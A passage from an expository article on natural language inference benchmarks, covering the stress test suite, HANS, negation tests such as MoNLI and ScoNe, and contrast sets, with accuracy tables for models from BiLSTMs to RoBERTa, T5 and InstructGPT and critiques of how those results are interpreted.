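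The correct label for every pair in the antonymy part is "contradiction", so a model that always gives that answer scores 100%, and a model that always predicts entailment when word overlap is high scores 0%. The labels are also less reliable in this part. In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators accepted "contradiction" for only 86.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

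Naik and colleagues tested six models that predate BERT. Two years later, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo ran the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the same pairs in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020). All three are transformers, networks that relate every word in the input to every other. The table shows accuracy on matched MNLI and on the matched version of each part (the numerical part has only one version). The last column is the unweighted average of the six parts.

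| Model | MNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling | Antonymy | Numerical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 40.4 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 44.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 42.8 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
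| Gated BiLSTM | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 37.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

(A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions.)

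For the 2018 models, the two competence parts give the clearest evidence of a shortcut. On antonymy, an average of 86% of the four strongest models' errors were "entailment", the answer that high overlap suggests. On numerical reasoning, Naik and colleagues looked at the pairs that both the best and the worst model got wrong, and 78% of those errors were "entailment". Most of the rest were entailed pairs containing "more than" or "less than" that the models called contradictions. Crowd workers often used those two phrases when writing contradictions for MNLI.

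Adding the phrase with "not" made the 2018 models more likely to answer "neutral" but no more likely to answer "contradiction". Naik and colleagues conclude that the drop in overlap hurt the models more than the negation word did, so the negation test mainly measured the effect of overlap.

The transformers' scores fit that explanation. The phrase "and true is true" contains no negation, but it lowers RoBERTa's score by 25.7 points, BERT's by 24.8 and XLNet's by 18.2. The phrase with "not" lowers them by 5.3, 3.9 and 11.0 points more, respectively. So between 62% and 86% of the fall on the negation part occurs without a negation word.

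On the negation part, Aspillaga and colleagues report that BERT called 93% of the entailed pairs neutral, and XLNet 91%. (The paper doesn't define these percentages, but they can't be shares of all errors, because the set has too few entailed pairs.) RoBERTa did the reverse and called 85% of the neutral pairs entailed, which is odd, since nothing in the phrase suggests entailment. On the numerical part, XLNet was best on entailed pairs and RoBERTa on neutral ones. An accidental swap of RoBERTa's codes for these two labels in the analysis would explain both results, but that is only a guess. Either way, the main errors reported for all three models are between entailment and neutral. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are fragile to phrases with strong negation words, but their figures better support the weaker claim that transformers are fragile to irrelevant phrases in the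 hypothesis.

They also tested for hypothesis cues in general by removing the premises from the development set. All three transformers then scored 35% to 36%, the same as always giving the most common label, and the paper concludes that they don't exploit annotation artifacts. This doesn't follow, because every training pair had included a premise, and the models may simply give one answer throughout when it is missing. Models that don't use the cues on such unfamiliar input can still use them when both sentences are present, as the gaps on hard subsets suggest.

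### Why the position of the phrase matters

Adding five copies of "and true is true" to the premise lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 2.5 points, while adding a single copy to the hypothesis lowers it by 25.7. Because these two tests differ in both the position and the number of copies, Aspillaga and colleagues varied each separately, testing XLNet with one to five copies in either the premise or the hypothesis. Copies in the premise made almost no difference, however many there were. One copy in the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it again, almost to its original level. The other models behaved similarly.

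Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the models attend more to the hypothesis, but the task itself could also explain the errors. Material in the premise that the hypothesis doesn't mention rarely affects the label, but anything extra in the hypothesis needs support from the premise. In the training data, an unsupported addition usually makes the pair neutral. A model that has learned this correctly, but doesn't recognise that "true is true" adds no information, would make exactly the errors that BERT and XLNet made.

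The recovery with more copies is harder to explain, because five copies should do more harm than one if low overlap alone caused the errors. Perhaps a phrase repeated five times is easier to recognise as padding, whereas a single copy looks like part of the claim. If so, the word-overlap score partly measures how a model handles one strange sentence.

Retraining experiments also suggest that the distraction parts test a narrow skill. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) trained models further on a small number of pairs from each part it studied. This removed the gap on word overlap and negation but did not significantly improve results on spelling errors or length mismatch. On numerical reasoning, it closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original data.

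A model may have closed the gap just by learning to ignore one particular phrase. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every MNLI training pair with "and false is not true" in the hypothesis and retrained the BiLSTM. It reached 68.9% on the negation part, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. When they changed the test phrase to "green is not red", its accuracy was 49.0%. A high score on a distraction part is therefore convincing only if the model has never trained on the phrase.

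### Replacing a single word

Transformers improved most on antonymy, where the best 2018 model scored 36.4% and XLNet scored 74.7%. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) used similar substitutions for a whole test. It took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word in each, such as "wine" with "champagne" or "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Three networks without outside word knowledge scored between 52% and 66% on the 8,193 pairs, compared with 85% to 88% on SNLI.

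A lack of word knowledge explains these results better than a reliance on hypothesis cues. ESIM got 40% of contradictions right if the two swapped words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and 98.5% if they had at least 100 times. It scored 96% on colours, which are common in SNLI, and 3% on planets, which are rare. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of word relations, scored 83.5% on the whole test. High overlap probably caused some of the errors too, since ESIM correctly labelled 99.7% of the synonym pairs, for which the right answer is "entailment".

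High scores on this test call for some caution because 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would beat every system in the 2018 paper. Pretraining exposes a model to many more words than SNLI does, and newer models have probably closed most of the gap, judging by their progress on the antonymy part.

### Later scores and what an average hides

Scores on the suite kept rising after the 2020 study, partly because of training data. Nie and colleagues report that their RoBERTa models reach the high 80s on antonymy, numerical reasoning, length mismatch and spelling errors. Aspillaga and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, had scored 64% on antonymy and 65% on numerical reasoning. Nie and colleagues found their adversarial training pairs particularly useful for those two tests, as well as for negation and word overlap. Scores on the suite can therefore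 rise without a larger model.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists still higher scores for the matched pairs: 89.1% on antonymy, 89.5% on length mismatch and about 90% on every kind of spelling error. The antonymy score is about as high as the labels allow, if annotators reject one in seven of them. The two parts that add a phrase to the hypothesis remain the hardest of those listed, with scores of 83.1% on word overlap and 76.8% on negation.

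Papers sometimes report such a suite as a single average, which can hide large differences. In the table above, RiverCorners and the gated BiLSTM average 47.5% and 47.4%, but RiverCorners scores 25 points higher on antonymy and 15 points lower on length mismatch.

An average can also hide parts that move in opposite directions as models improve. The next table gives the gap between accuracy on matched MNLI and accuracy on each part, for two recurrent networks and RoBERTa-large.

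| Part | BiLSTM | Stacked BiLSTM | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 13.2 | 27.0 | 25.7 |
| Negation | 18.8 | 34.7 | 31.0 |
| Length mismatch | 20.5 | 26.0 | 2.5 |
| Spelling error | 5.2 | 23.1 | 4.7 |
| Antonymy | 57.0 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| Numerical reasoning | 38.9 | 53.0 | 25.1 |
| Average | 25.6 | 37.1 | 19.2 |

From the plain BiLSTM to RoBERTa-large, the average gap shrinks by six points, as expected if better models rely less on shortcuts. But the gaps on word overlap and negation grow by about 12 points each. Part of this growth is mechanical, because a model with 70% accuracy has fewer points to lose than one with 90%. Counting errors avoids this problem, and it shows MNLI errors falling by 66% but errors on the negation part falling by only 16%. If the comparison starts from the stacked BiLSTM instead, all six gaps shrink, though the two for added phrases barely do.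 The suite can support either answer on whether larger models drop shortcuts, depending on which part and which older model are used for the comparison.

All three distraction parts keep the label fixed, so they can't show whether a model understands a negation that changes the meaning.

### HANS and its templates

HANS, the test by McCoy and colleagues, uses entirely new sentences. It targets three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. The table lists each heuristic with an example where it fails, the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it, and BERT-base's accuracy when the correct answer is entailment and when it isn't.

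| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Example of failure | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT-base, entailed / not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95 / 16 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99 / 4 |
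| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98 / 16 |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ near the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V". A program fills the noun and verb slots to make 1,000 pairs per template, or 30,000 pairs from all 30 templates. Every noun in the vocabulary makes sense with every verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible. When an example depends on a verb taking a particular kind of clause, that verb appears in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction needed.

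HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The premise "The judge helped the actor" does not rule out that the actor also helped the judge, so a strict reader would label "The actor helped the judge" neutral. Under the looser MNLI convention, it could be a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues avoid this dispute by counting both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

Half of the pairs are entailed. A model that follows the heuristics answers "entailment" every time, gets those 15,000 right and the other 15,000 wrong, and scores 50%. A model that always answers "neutral" or guesses at random also scores about 50%, so telling these models apart requires separate scores for the two halves. DAM, ESIM and a third network called SPINN scored at least 93% on each part of the entailed half and at most 11% on each part of the non-entailed half, which is very strong evidence that they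 followed the heuristics or something close to them.

People don't make this error. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but their accuracy was about the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT-base did better than the older networks, but only on some templates. It got half of the pairs right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that follows a word like "if" or "unless". It got 39% right when the premise contained "and", as in the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored zero when the subject and object changed places. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT very probably represents the difference between subjects and objects, since it does well on other grammatical tests, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that distinction.

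Their retraining experiment supports this. After training on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, BERT-base scored 100% on HANS. They also withheld some templates from the extra training data to test whether BERT would generalize to them, and for several it did. But for entailed passives ("The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors"), accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The extra data still contained passives that did not entail the hypothesis, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. A perfect HANS score can therefore come from one shortcut replacing another, so it is good evidence of inference only if the model hasn't trained on similar templates.

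### Size, pretraining text and training time on HANS

HANS provides some of the best evidence that scale removes shortcuts. The table combines results from Tu and colleagues with two sets from Bhargava and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same models with an off-the-shelf training program and with one of their own. All models were trained on ordinary MNLI.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava, off-the-shelf program | Bhargava, own program |
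|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | – | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | – | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 62.5 | 54.0 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Among the BERT models, scores in every column rise with size. BERT-tiny was 64% accurate on MNLI but scored 50.0% in all three runs of the first program, as expected from a model that always gives the same answer. ALBERT-large almost matches the first BERT-large score with a twentieth of the parameters, but its layers share parameters, so the count understates the size of the network doing the computation.

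More pretraining text helps at least as much as more parameters. In Tu and colleagues' results, BERT-large scores 8.9 points higher than BERT-base, and RoBERTa-base, at 74.1%, scores 11.6 points higher than BERT-base. Size matters less for models pretrained on the larger body of text, with RoBERTa-large only 3.0 points ahead of RoBERTa-base.

How a model is fine-tuned makes a difference of similar size. BERT-base scores 54% on HANS with one of Bhargava and colleagues' programs and 69% with the other, although its MNLI accuracy is 84% with both. They also tried adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a model whose other parameters stay fixed. With adapters, BERT-large scored 84.8% on MNLI, about one point below ordinary fine-tuning, but 57.2% on HANS, almost 15 points below. Comparisons between models are therefore reliable only within a column, and even those need caution, because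 *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports large variation between models with similar test scores.

Training time accounts for some of the differences between studies. Tu and colleagues saw BERT-base level off on MNLI after about three passes over the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured how strongly five sizes of BERT relied on the overlap heuristic during training. All five relied on it heavily at first and less as training went on, and by the end the larger models tended to rely on it less than the smaller ones. Some other models, including a version of RoBERTa, did not show this decline. A researcher who stops training BERT when its MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore find more shortcut use than one who continues with the same model and data.

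Tu and colleagues attribute the effect to the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic. They count 727 non-entailment pairs in which the premise contains every hypothesis word. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they used different matching rules. Models fit these rare pairs more slowly than the rest, which is why extra passes help. When Tu and colleagues removed such pairs, most of the pretrained models dropped to near chance.

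The explanation also implies that models should improve most on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, because about 85% of the 727 pairs resemble it. The table gives accuracy on each part, with entailed and non-entailed pairs combined.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| BERT-base, several datasets | 89.5 | 61.9 | 53.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |

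The middle row is BERT-base trained on MNLI, SNLI and two sets of paraphrase data. Its gain is almost entirely on lexical overlap, as predicted. Tu and colleagues describe RoBERTa-base's improvement as mainly on lexical overlap too, but it gains 12.7 points there and about 11 on each of the other two parts. Their description holds only if improvement is measured as the relative fall in errors, which is 52% on lexical overlap and 24% to 27% on the other parts. More pretraining text may therefore also help with constructions that are rare in MNLI, although with subsequence accuracy at 64%, the model could still be using the shortcut often.

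The same models make much less progress on PAWS, a paraphrase test that also targets word overlap. It includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which share their words but differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues trained the models on ordinary question pairs and tested them on 677 PAWS pairs. BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. A BERT-base network with no pretraining scored 40.6%.

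Their explanation is that PAWS needs more counterexamples than the training data supply. When they trained models directly on the tests, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 pairs. HANS sentences average 9 words and follow a handful of patterns, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar. The improvement on HANS is real, but it comes from short sentences whose patterns a model can learn from very few examples.

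## Negation as an added phrase and as a change of meaning

The stress test adds the phrase "and false is not true", which doesn't change the label, so a model that ignored every "not" would do no worse on it. Other tests put the "not" where it decides the label, and a model that ignores it fails them. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets the stress test wrong whenever the pair isn't a contradiction. It gets some pairs in the other tests right by luck, because negating a hypothesis often does produce a contradiction. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the other.

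Standard training data allow models to ignore negation or to treat it as a sign of contradiction. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, report that negation is underrepresented in NLI datasets and that one can often ignore it and still choose the right label. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) extends this finding to eight corpora. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, counted only 38 SNLI examples with a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, or 4%. When an SNLI hypothesis contains a word such as "nobody" or "no", the label is usually contradiction.

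### Adding "not" to existing pairs

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark in which negation matters. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that they drew 500 pairs at random from each of three datasets, SNLI, MNLI and the older RTE. They made three new pairs from each original by negating the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. Annotators labelled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand.

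In an invented example, the original premise "A man is playing a guitar" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument". The table shows the three new pairs and the answer each habit would produce.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Skipping "not" | "Not" in the hypothesis means contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not playing a guitar | Playing an instrument | Neutral | Entailment | No prediction |
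| Playing a guitar | Not playing an instrument | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Not playing a guitar | Not playing an instrument | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |

A model that ignores "not" gets all three pairs wrong, while a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets the second right and the third wrong. Hossain and colleagues report that transformers struggle with the new pairs. An overall score doesn't distinguish the two habits, so researchers also need to count which wrong labels the model chose for each of the three pairs.

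### Plants and flowers

Geiger and colleagues built a narrower test, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), around the fact that negation reverses entailment between a specific word and a general one. They took sentences from the SNLI training set and replaced a noun with a more general word (a hypernym) or a more specific one (a hyponym), using only words that also occur in that training set. The original and edited sentences form two pairs, one in each direction, and one pair is always entailment and the other neutral. In 1,476 of the pairs no negation affects the replaced word, and in the other 1,202 a "not" does.

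One of their sentences is "The three children are not holding plants." Replacing "plants" with "flowers" gives "The three children are not holding flowers." Let $P$ be the situations in which the children hold plants and $F$ those in which they hold flowers. Every flower is a plant, so $F$ lies inside $P$, and anything outside $P$ must also be outside $F$:

$$F \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; \overline{P} \subseteq \overline{F}$$

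Children who are not holding plants cannot be holding flowers, so the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction, the label is neutral, because children who are not holding flowers may still be holding ferns. Without the "not", the two labels would swap, since holding flowers entails holding plants, but children holding plants may be holding something other than flowers.

| Pair | Correct label | Skipping "not" | "Not" means contradiction | High overlap means entailment |
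|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not plants / not flowers | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Not flowers / not plants | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Geiger and colleagues tested four models trained on SNLI. CBOW averages word vectors, ignoring their order, and the other three models appeared in earlier tests. The fourth column of the table below is calculated as 100 minus the score on pairs without negation, which is roughly what a model would score on the negated pairs if it ignored "not" and knew the words equally well. The last two columns give scores after further training on some of the negated pairs.

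| Model | SNLI | No negation | Expected if "not" is skipped | With negation | With negation, after further training | SNLI, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 13.4 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 94.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |

BERT is the best of the four on SNLI and by far the worst on the negated pairs. This may be because BERT has learned best how plants relate to flowers, and applies that relation in the same direction whether or not the sentence contains "not". That explanation is more likely than a trend of better models understanding negation less. ESIM's 39.4% doesn't show understanding either, since guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

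The score of 2.2% alone doesn't rule out the contradiction cue. A model trained on SNLI can answer "contradiction", and if it always did so here and the scoring counted that as an error, it would get 0%. High overlap is a poor explanation, because a model relying on it would get 50%.

Geiger and colleagues trace the failure to gaps in the training data. Adding MNLI to the training set barely changed the results, even though it has 18,000 pairs with two negations. This is perhaps because few of those pairs depend on the relation between a general word and a specific one. After further training on MoNLI's own negated pairs, all four models reached at least 90%, but only BERT kept its SNLI accuracy, while ESIM's fell by 31 points. None of the replaced words in these training pairs appeared in the test pairs, so a model couldn't pass by memorising that "not plants" goes with "not flowers".

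Two further runs help to separate what pretraining contributes. A pretrained BERT that trained on the negated pairs without ever seeing SNLI scored 96.7%, while a BERT network with no pretraining at all scored 62.3%. Pretraining seems to supply the relations between words, and a few hundred examples are enough to teach the reversal. (Geiger and colleagues take the 62.3%, which is above chance, as a sign that MoNLI has some artifacts of its own.)

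They also looked inside the retrained BERT for a simple algorithm that finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if "not" is present. When they changed the model's internal vectors, its answers on large subsets of MoNLI changed as they would if the model used this algorithm. This is better evidence of a learned rule than accuracy alone. But every "not" in these training pairs acts on the replaced word, so the model could succeed without learning which negations matter.

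### Which negations count

*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tested this by turning each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI pairs into a contrast set of six items. The items differ in how many negations they contain and whether each negation has scope over the replaced word, meaning that it affects that part of the sentence. In the slightly shortened examples below, the hypothesis repeats the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse".

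| Condition | Premise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse | Neutral |
| One without scope | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | Neutral |
| Two without scope | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | Neutral |
| Two with scope | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | Neutral |
| One with scope | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | Entailment |
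| One with, one without | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | Entailment |

Two negations with scope cancel out, so the label changes only in the last two conditions. A model that ignores every negation gets the first four conditions right and the last two wrong, for an average accuracy of 67%.

She and her colleagues tested DeBERTa-v3-base and RoBERTa-large, first after fine-tuning on standard NLI data and then after further training on negation datasets. The last column shows averages computed from the six scores.

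| Model and training | None | One without scope | Two without scope | Two with scope | One with scope | One with, one without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping every negation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa, standard | 82.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 58.4 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 65.8 |
| DeBERTa, plus Hossain's pairs | 91.3 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 66.5 |
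| RoBERTa, plus Hossain's pairs | 93.1 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 73.2 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 65.8 |
| DeBERTa, plus MoNLI | 96.2 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 8.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus MoNLI | 85.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Either, plus MoNLI and ScoNe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

This settles what MoNLI left open, at least for these two models. RoBERTa ignores the negation, and any tendency to answer "contradiction" when it sees "not" has little effect on its answers. Its accuracy stays at about 97% in the three conditions where the negations make no difference and drops to 5% or less in the other two. If "not" made it answer "contradiction", its accuracy would fall in all five.

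This agrees with the stress test, where most of RoBERTa-large's loss occurred even when the added phrase had no "not". The rest could come from a rule that predicts contradiction when only the hypothesis has a "not". ScoNe can't detect that rule, because its negations appear in both sentences.

Ignoring "not" also differs from relying on annotation artifacts. The relation between "horse" and "racehorse" is a valid reason for the label in an ordinary sentence, but the model still uses it the same way when a negation reverses the direction of entailment. The model lacks a skill, although it did not need that skill to fit training data in which negation rarely matters.

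Training RoBERTa on Hossain's pairs makes it reverse its answer more often but does little to limit those reversals to the cases that require them. It gains 12 to 18 points in the two conditions where the label changes but loses 23 where two negations cancel, and its average stays at 65.8%.

The models trained on MoNLI fail only when two negations have scope, where they score below 9%. They reverse the relation when a single negation has scope and leave it unchanged when the negation lies elsewhere in the sentence, so they aren't just counting negations. This pattern fits a local rule that reverses the relation whenever "not" is attached to the verb before the replaced noun. Under that rule, in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", "did not fall" reverses the relation and "no way" has no effect. The result is similar but weaker on MED, a crowdsourced dataset about the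 same kind of inference, where the two models score 59% and 45% when two negations have scope.

So a model could get a perfect MoNLI score with a rule that fails once a second negation has scope. The perfect scores in the last row of the table call for similar caution. The test sentences used new nouns but followed the same six designs as the training data, and She and colleagues note that nearly all the negations are the word "not".

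### The same six conditions with a prompted model

In January 2023, she and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used six prompts, each with and without worked examples, and counted any response containing "yes" as entailment and everything else as neutral. The table shows results for text-davinci-003, the newer of the two versions they tested; the older version did worse throughout.

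| Prompt | None | One without scope | Two without scope | Two with scope | One with scope | One with, one without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this true?", no examples | 98 | 86 | 80 | 43 | 66 | 47 | 70 |
| "Is this true?", with examples | 94 | 90 | 94 | 64 | 36 | 37 | 69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 90 | 88 | 94 | 72 | 52 | 46 | 73 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with examples | 99 | 97 | 98 | 89 | 69 | 43 | 82 |

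With the best prompt, InstructGPT averages 82%, the same as DeBERTa after training on MoNLI, but the two models fail on different sentences. DeBERTa's errors are nearly all on sentences where two negations cancel. InstructGPT handles most of those and fails where one negation remains in force. The average also doesn't show how rarely InstructGPT could get a whole set right. Because it scored 43% in the last condition, it can't have labelled all six items correctly in more than 43% of the sets.

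The worked examples didn't reliably help. For the "Is this true?" prompt, they all contained a negation that reversed the relation, the pattern InstructGPT needed, but accuracy with one such negation fell from 66% to 36%. One prompt omitted from the table scored exactly 50% in every condition. This is probably a scoring artefact, since its worked examples used the labels "entailment" and "neutral" while the program checked for "yes".

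The contradiction cue is again a poor explanation. If "not" simply made InstructGPT answer no, it would score about 50% wherever a negation appeared, because half the pairs are entailed. With the best prompt, it scores 97% and 98% when the negations lack scope. Ignoring negation explains more of the errors, but InstructGPT often does take it into account, since it scores 69% when one negation has scope.

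To test whether the format caused the errors, She and colleagues wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories for InstructGPT to continue. In one set, Glen finds out that his new school requires calculus. He is a fan of learning maths in one version, is not a fan in another, and "isn't just a fan" but obsessive in the third. The researchers judged 92% of the continuations coherent without examples in the prompt and 95% with them. Stories in which a negation applied, as in "is not a fan", did about as well as the rest. They conclude that InstructGPT can reason about negation but struggles with NLI pairs turned into prompts.

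That conclusion is reasonable but probably a little strong. Someone who is "not a fan" of maths will dislike a calculus course, and a model can continue that story from the familiar phrase alone, without working out that the absence of a general thing rules out a specific one. The stories show that InstructGPT doesn't ignore "not" everywhere, but they don't show that it has the skill MoNLI tests.

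### Four kinds of negation in NLI Diagnostics

The fine-tuned models discussed so far have at most a few hundred million parameters. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* covers models with up to 13 billion and includes results on NLI Diagnostics, a set of expert-written pairs sorted by linguistic phenomenon. For each category, the table shows whichever of 19 SNLI-trained models had the best accuracy relative to its own accuracy on SNLI, so the rows describe different models. The category sizes are inferred from the percentages. The last column shows results for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model prompted with a few examples.

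| Category | Best model | SNLI | Category | Pairs (approx.) | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negation | T5-3B | 92.2 | 92.9 | 28 | 64.3 |
| Morphological negation | RoBERTa-large | 91.6 | 87.2 | 26 | 65.4 |
| Negation | T5-11B | 92.1 | 74.4 | 82 | 64.6 |
| Upward monotone | GPT-2-large | 89.2 | 78.4 | 34 | 41.2 |
| Downward monotone | T5-11B | 92.1 | 23.3 | 30 | 33.3 |

In "upward monotone" sentences, a specific word entails a general one, as "flowers" entails "plants", while in "downward monotone" sentences the direction is reversed, as it is after "not". The difference between 78.4% and 23.3% therefore repeats the MoNLI result with pairs not generated from SNLI and a model about a hundred times the size of BERT-base.

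T5-11B got about 7 of the 30 downward pairs right, fewer than guessing among three labels would give on average. The standard error is about 8 points, but even allowing for that, the score is far below 92%. No other model in the group can have done much better. The highest SNLI accuracy listed is 92.2%, so any model with a noticeably better score on these pairs would have replaced T5-11B in the table. Other training data help little. Even with models fine-tuned on MNLI included, the best score on the weakest category is 30.0%. That category must be the downward monotone pairs, because SNLI-trained models reach at least 47% on every other category.

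The 92.9% score on double negation may well come from the same fault, though it looks like the opposite result. Two negations that cancel don't change the label, so a model that ignores both still labels the pair correctly. DeBERTa with standard training did this in ScoNe, scoring 91% when two negations had scope and 5% when one did. Morphological negation, as in "unhappy", is different because a model can treat the word as an ordinary antonym, and the stress tests showed that pretrained models had become much better at antonyms.

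The plain negation category is the hardest to assign. T5-11B missed about 21 of 82 pairs, but the accuracy alone doesn't show whether those errors came from skipping "not", from the contradiction cue or from some other difficulty in the sentence. None of the results on negation that decides the label is good evidence for the contradiction cue, and those on MoNLI, ScoNe and the downward monotone pairs point to a reversal that the models hadn't learned.

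Fine-tuned models did not gain the missing skill by being larger, but they learned it quickly from suitable training pairs. There is less evidence on prompted models, and it is older. Mistral-7B scored 33.3% on the downward monotone pairs, no better than guessing, but it also scored below 70% on SNLI, so its failure on those pairs may have little to do with negation. Mistral-7B and the InstructGPT version that She and colleagues tested are both far weaker than the prompted models of 2026, so only new tests can show whether the newer models fail in the same way.

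## Contrast sets for inference

*ScoNe* groups its sentences into contrast sets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had already proposed such sets for test data in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). An expert builds each set by making one or more small edits to a test item.

### Small edits around one test item

A model's decision boundary is the line between the inputs to which it gives one label and the inputs to which it gives another. Crowdsourced data have gaps that can hide a badly placed boundary. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in entailed pairs. A model can therefore treat both words as ruling out entailment, and the ordinary test set will rarely penalise it, because it has the same gaps. Nobody can fill all the gaps, but an expert can fill a few around a single item. Formally, a contrast set for the item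 $x$ is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $x'$ is a similar input, $y'$ is its correct label and $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are. No standard distance between sentences exists, so Gardner and colleagues leave it to the expert to judge what counts as a small edit.

The edits should change the label but keep the cue words, because a model that follows the cue will then give the same answer for the original and edited examples and get at least one wrong. Gardner and colleagues also make the edits without using a model, which avoids the bias against one particular model that affects AFLite and ANLI.

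The invented contrast set below uses the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and assumes a model that tends to predict entailment when the hypothesis contains a generic noun such as "animals".

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
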